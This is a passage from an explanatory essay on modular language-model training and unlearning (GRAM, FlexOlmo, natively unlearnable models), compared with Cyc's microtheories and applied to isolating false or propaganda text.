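The model had 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on these four subjects amounted to 1 percent of the general text. One training run produced five versions of the model: one with every module off and four with a single module on. Producing the same five versions by filtering the text takes five training runs. GRAM came close to the performance of the filtered models with a fifth of the training compute.

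The researchers reported more detailed figures for a smaller model trained on children's stories, where the special subjects were topics such as alien encounters:

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

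*A score of 1 matches an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.77 matches that model after 77 percent of its training.*

A model can score as high as 0.77 on a topic it is supposed to have lost because a story about aliens mostly uses the same language as other stories, so the model can predict much of it without having learned about aliens. In tests on the four technical subjects with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap in score between kept and removed subjects grew with model size. GRAM stayed close to filtering at all sizes, apart from an unexpectedly high score on the kept subject at 5 billion parameters, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in their training procedure. They trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes.

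When all the text had labels, a simpler method did about as well as GRAM. It trains the core on general text first, then fine-tunes a small add-on for each subject. These add-ons worked less well when several were on at once, while GRAM's virology score held steady with all four modules on, even though that combination never occurred in training.

GRAM had a larger advantage when half the text had no labels. It scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while filtering and the add-ons both scored 0.85, though its general score was slightly lower than filtering's. Absorption is a likely reason for the advantage, but Roland and colleagues haven't tested it directly. They also don't know whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

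### A module for each data owner or article

FlexOlmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), separates text by its owner. In Shi, Bhagia and colleagues' *FlexOlmo* (2025), each owner receives a public model with 7 billion parameters and trains a new module alongside it. The public model stays frozen, so the owner's text changes only the new module. The owner then shares the module but not the text.

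The full model had 37 billion parameters in eight modules, one public and seven trained on collections that stood in for private data. At each layer, a component called a router chose four modules for each token, based partly on how closely the token matched each owner's text. The full model averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone.

An owner can withdraw their text by having the module trained on it deleted. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news, but it did about as well on unrelated tasks. Deleting a module gives a stronger guarantee than GRAM does, because the owner's text never changed the shared parameters. The model may still retain a claim from the deleted module if the claim also appears in the public text or another owner's text.

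In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) divided text much more finely. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and treated each as a separate source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, and each article's title determined which 100 of the 8,000 were active for it. Different articles could share some of these neurons but almost never had the same 100, so the model didn't need a new module for every article.

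The model was trained without labels showing which facts appeared in only one article. The shared neurons are updated on every article, so later text tends to disturb a fact that appears only once. An article's own neurons get less interference and learn the fact first, which leaves little training signal for storing it in the shared neurons. Facts that appear in several articles build up in the shared neurons.

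When the researchers switched off an article's neurons, the model lost most facts found only in that article but kept those that other articles also stated. The few article-specific facts it kept could also be inferred by a model retrained without the article. A truth maintenance system behaves similarly when it withdraws page A but keeps the opening date because pages B and C support it. The network, however, has no label listing the pages that support a fact, and it can't distinguish independent pages from copies. If a thousand websites repeated the story about Weiss, the story would probably end up in the shared neurons.

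The same method can isolate fiction. In a second experiment, the researchers assigned a separate set of neurons to the Harry Potter books. The model continued the first book's opening with characters and places from the series when these neurons were on. When the researchers turned them off, the model continued the same opening with a passage about a city council, and it had no more knowledge of the books than a model that had never trained on them.

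### How modules compare with microtheories

Several features of Cyc have a rough counterpart in these models, but others have none:

| Feature | Cyc | Modules in a network |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | A context inherits from more general ones, at several levels | Modules share one core |
| Exceptions | A local statement overrides an inherited one | The network combines the outputs of the module and the core, and training determines which has more effect |
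| Consistency | Statements in a context must agree | Nothing checks this |
| Moving a claim | Requires a lifting rule | No rules, though text can change the core directly |
| Choosing a context | The question or the program specifies it | The developer sets a switch, or a router chooses |

The core is the closest parallel to Cyc. A context for baseball inherits what Cyc knows about sport, and the virology module similarly gets English grammar from the core instead of having to learn it. DEMix, which has no such core, did very badly on the children's stories. Roland and colleagues think this was because each module had to learn basic language for itself.

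Cyc requires the statements in a context to agree, but a module has no such requirement. If its training text gives two dates for the French duchy, the module will learn some of both. Two modules trained on conflicting text can also be active at the same time, and the network will combine their outputs without detecting the conflict.

Claims in a module's text can also pass into the core, and the method has no rule for which ones should. In experiments on children's stories, the researchers varied how often text on a special topic changed the core. When it never did, the model scored 0.69 on removed topics and 0.90 on general stories. When it always did, these scores rose to 0.89 and 0.97. Some of this mixing improves general knowledge, but the method can't let in useful grammar from a page while keeping out a false claim on it.

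Cyc can report a claim without accepting it, but a model with a module for Gravity Daily might not be able to do this with the site's claim. The model might use the cube law as if it were true when the module is on, and be unable to report what the site says when it is off. Developers could address this by adding the site's claims to the general text, rewritten to name their source, much as Lenat and Marcus proposed.

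### If the separated text were false

These language-model experiments separated text by subject, language or source, not by whether it was true. A network can easily recognise Spanish or biology because each has many words of its own. But a false page about a bridge can match a true one in subject, style and vocabulary, and differ only in the year it gives.

Masking might still work if every page is labeled. Suppose developers label the true page as trusted and the false one as untrusted. The true page trains the main part of the network to give 1931. The false page changes only the reserved part, which learns to change the answer to 1928. Setting the reserved part to zero should then restore 1931. But developers with complete labels could filter out the false page instead, with less work.

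If only some of the false pages were labelled, the result would depend on what the false pages had in common. Articles from the Pravda network repeat the same stories, so the reserved part might learn to predict them from the labelled articles and absorb the unlabelled ones too. Unrelated mistakes about dates have no such pattern, so learning one wouldn't help the reserved part predict another.

The reserved part might also learn the subject of the labelled pages instead of their false claims. If most of those pages were about the war in Ukraine, it could also store accurate information about the war, which would be lost when the part was removed. Training the rest of the network on trusted pages about the same subject would reduce this risk, because it would learn to predict accurate reports without the reserved part.

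Someone also has to decide which pages are false, and absorption could spread their mistakes. Shilov and colleagues introduced label errors at set rates in their bilingual tests, but a real labeller may repeat the same mistake. If a classifier keeps marking accurate pages from small local newspapers as unreliable, the reserved part will learn what those pages have in common and could then absorb similar pages that the classifier had not marked.

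The closest test with wrong answers used image classifiers. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) trained them on images that included some with wrong labels, and gave each image a few neurons that were active only for that image, in addition to the shared neurons. One classifier repeated the wrong label for 100 percent of the mislabeled images with all neurons on, but for only 0.1 percent with the image-specific neurons off. On a harder set of images, the figure fell from 99 to 3 percent.

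Nobody told the classifier which labels were wrong. The method worked because a mislabelled image is an exception to the patterns in the other images, so the classifier has to memorise it. The classifier also misclassified some unusual or ambiguous images with correct labels once their neurons were off. A text version of the method might therefore remove rare truths along with scattered errors. It probably wouldn't remove a coherent falsehood, because the shared neurons can learn the pattern it forms.

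If developers separate text by source, they don't have to judge each claim before training. They could give each website its own neurons, as Ghosal and colleagues did for articles, and decide later which sites to switch off. If they discovered that 150 sites belonged to one propaganda network, they could switch them all off without retraining. They would still have to decide before training which text gets its own neurons, and claims repeated across the 150 sites could remain in the neurons that all websites share. Giving the 150 sites a single set of neurons would reduce this problem, but developers could do that only if they knew before training that the sites were connected.

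Krestnikov's corpora of right and wrong mathematics would make a good first test of whether masking works with falsehoods. Researchers could label half of the wrong solutions, train a model with a reserved part, set that part to zero and measure the share of probability on the correct answer. If absorption works for falsehoods, that share should be well above the share for a model trained without the labelled solutions. The test should include both random errors and a coherent false rule, since only the rule gives the reserved part a pattern to learn.
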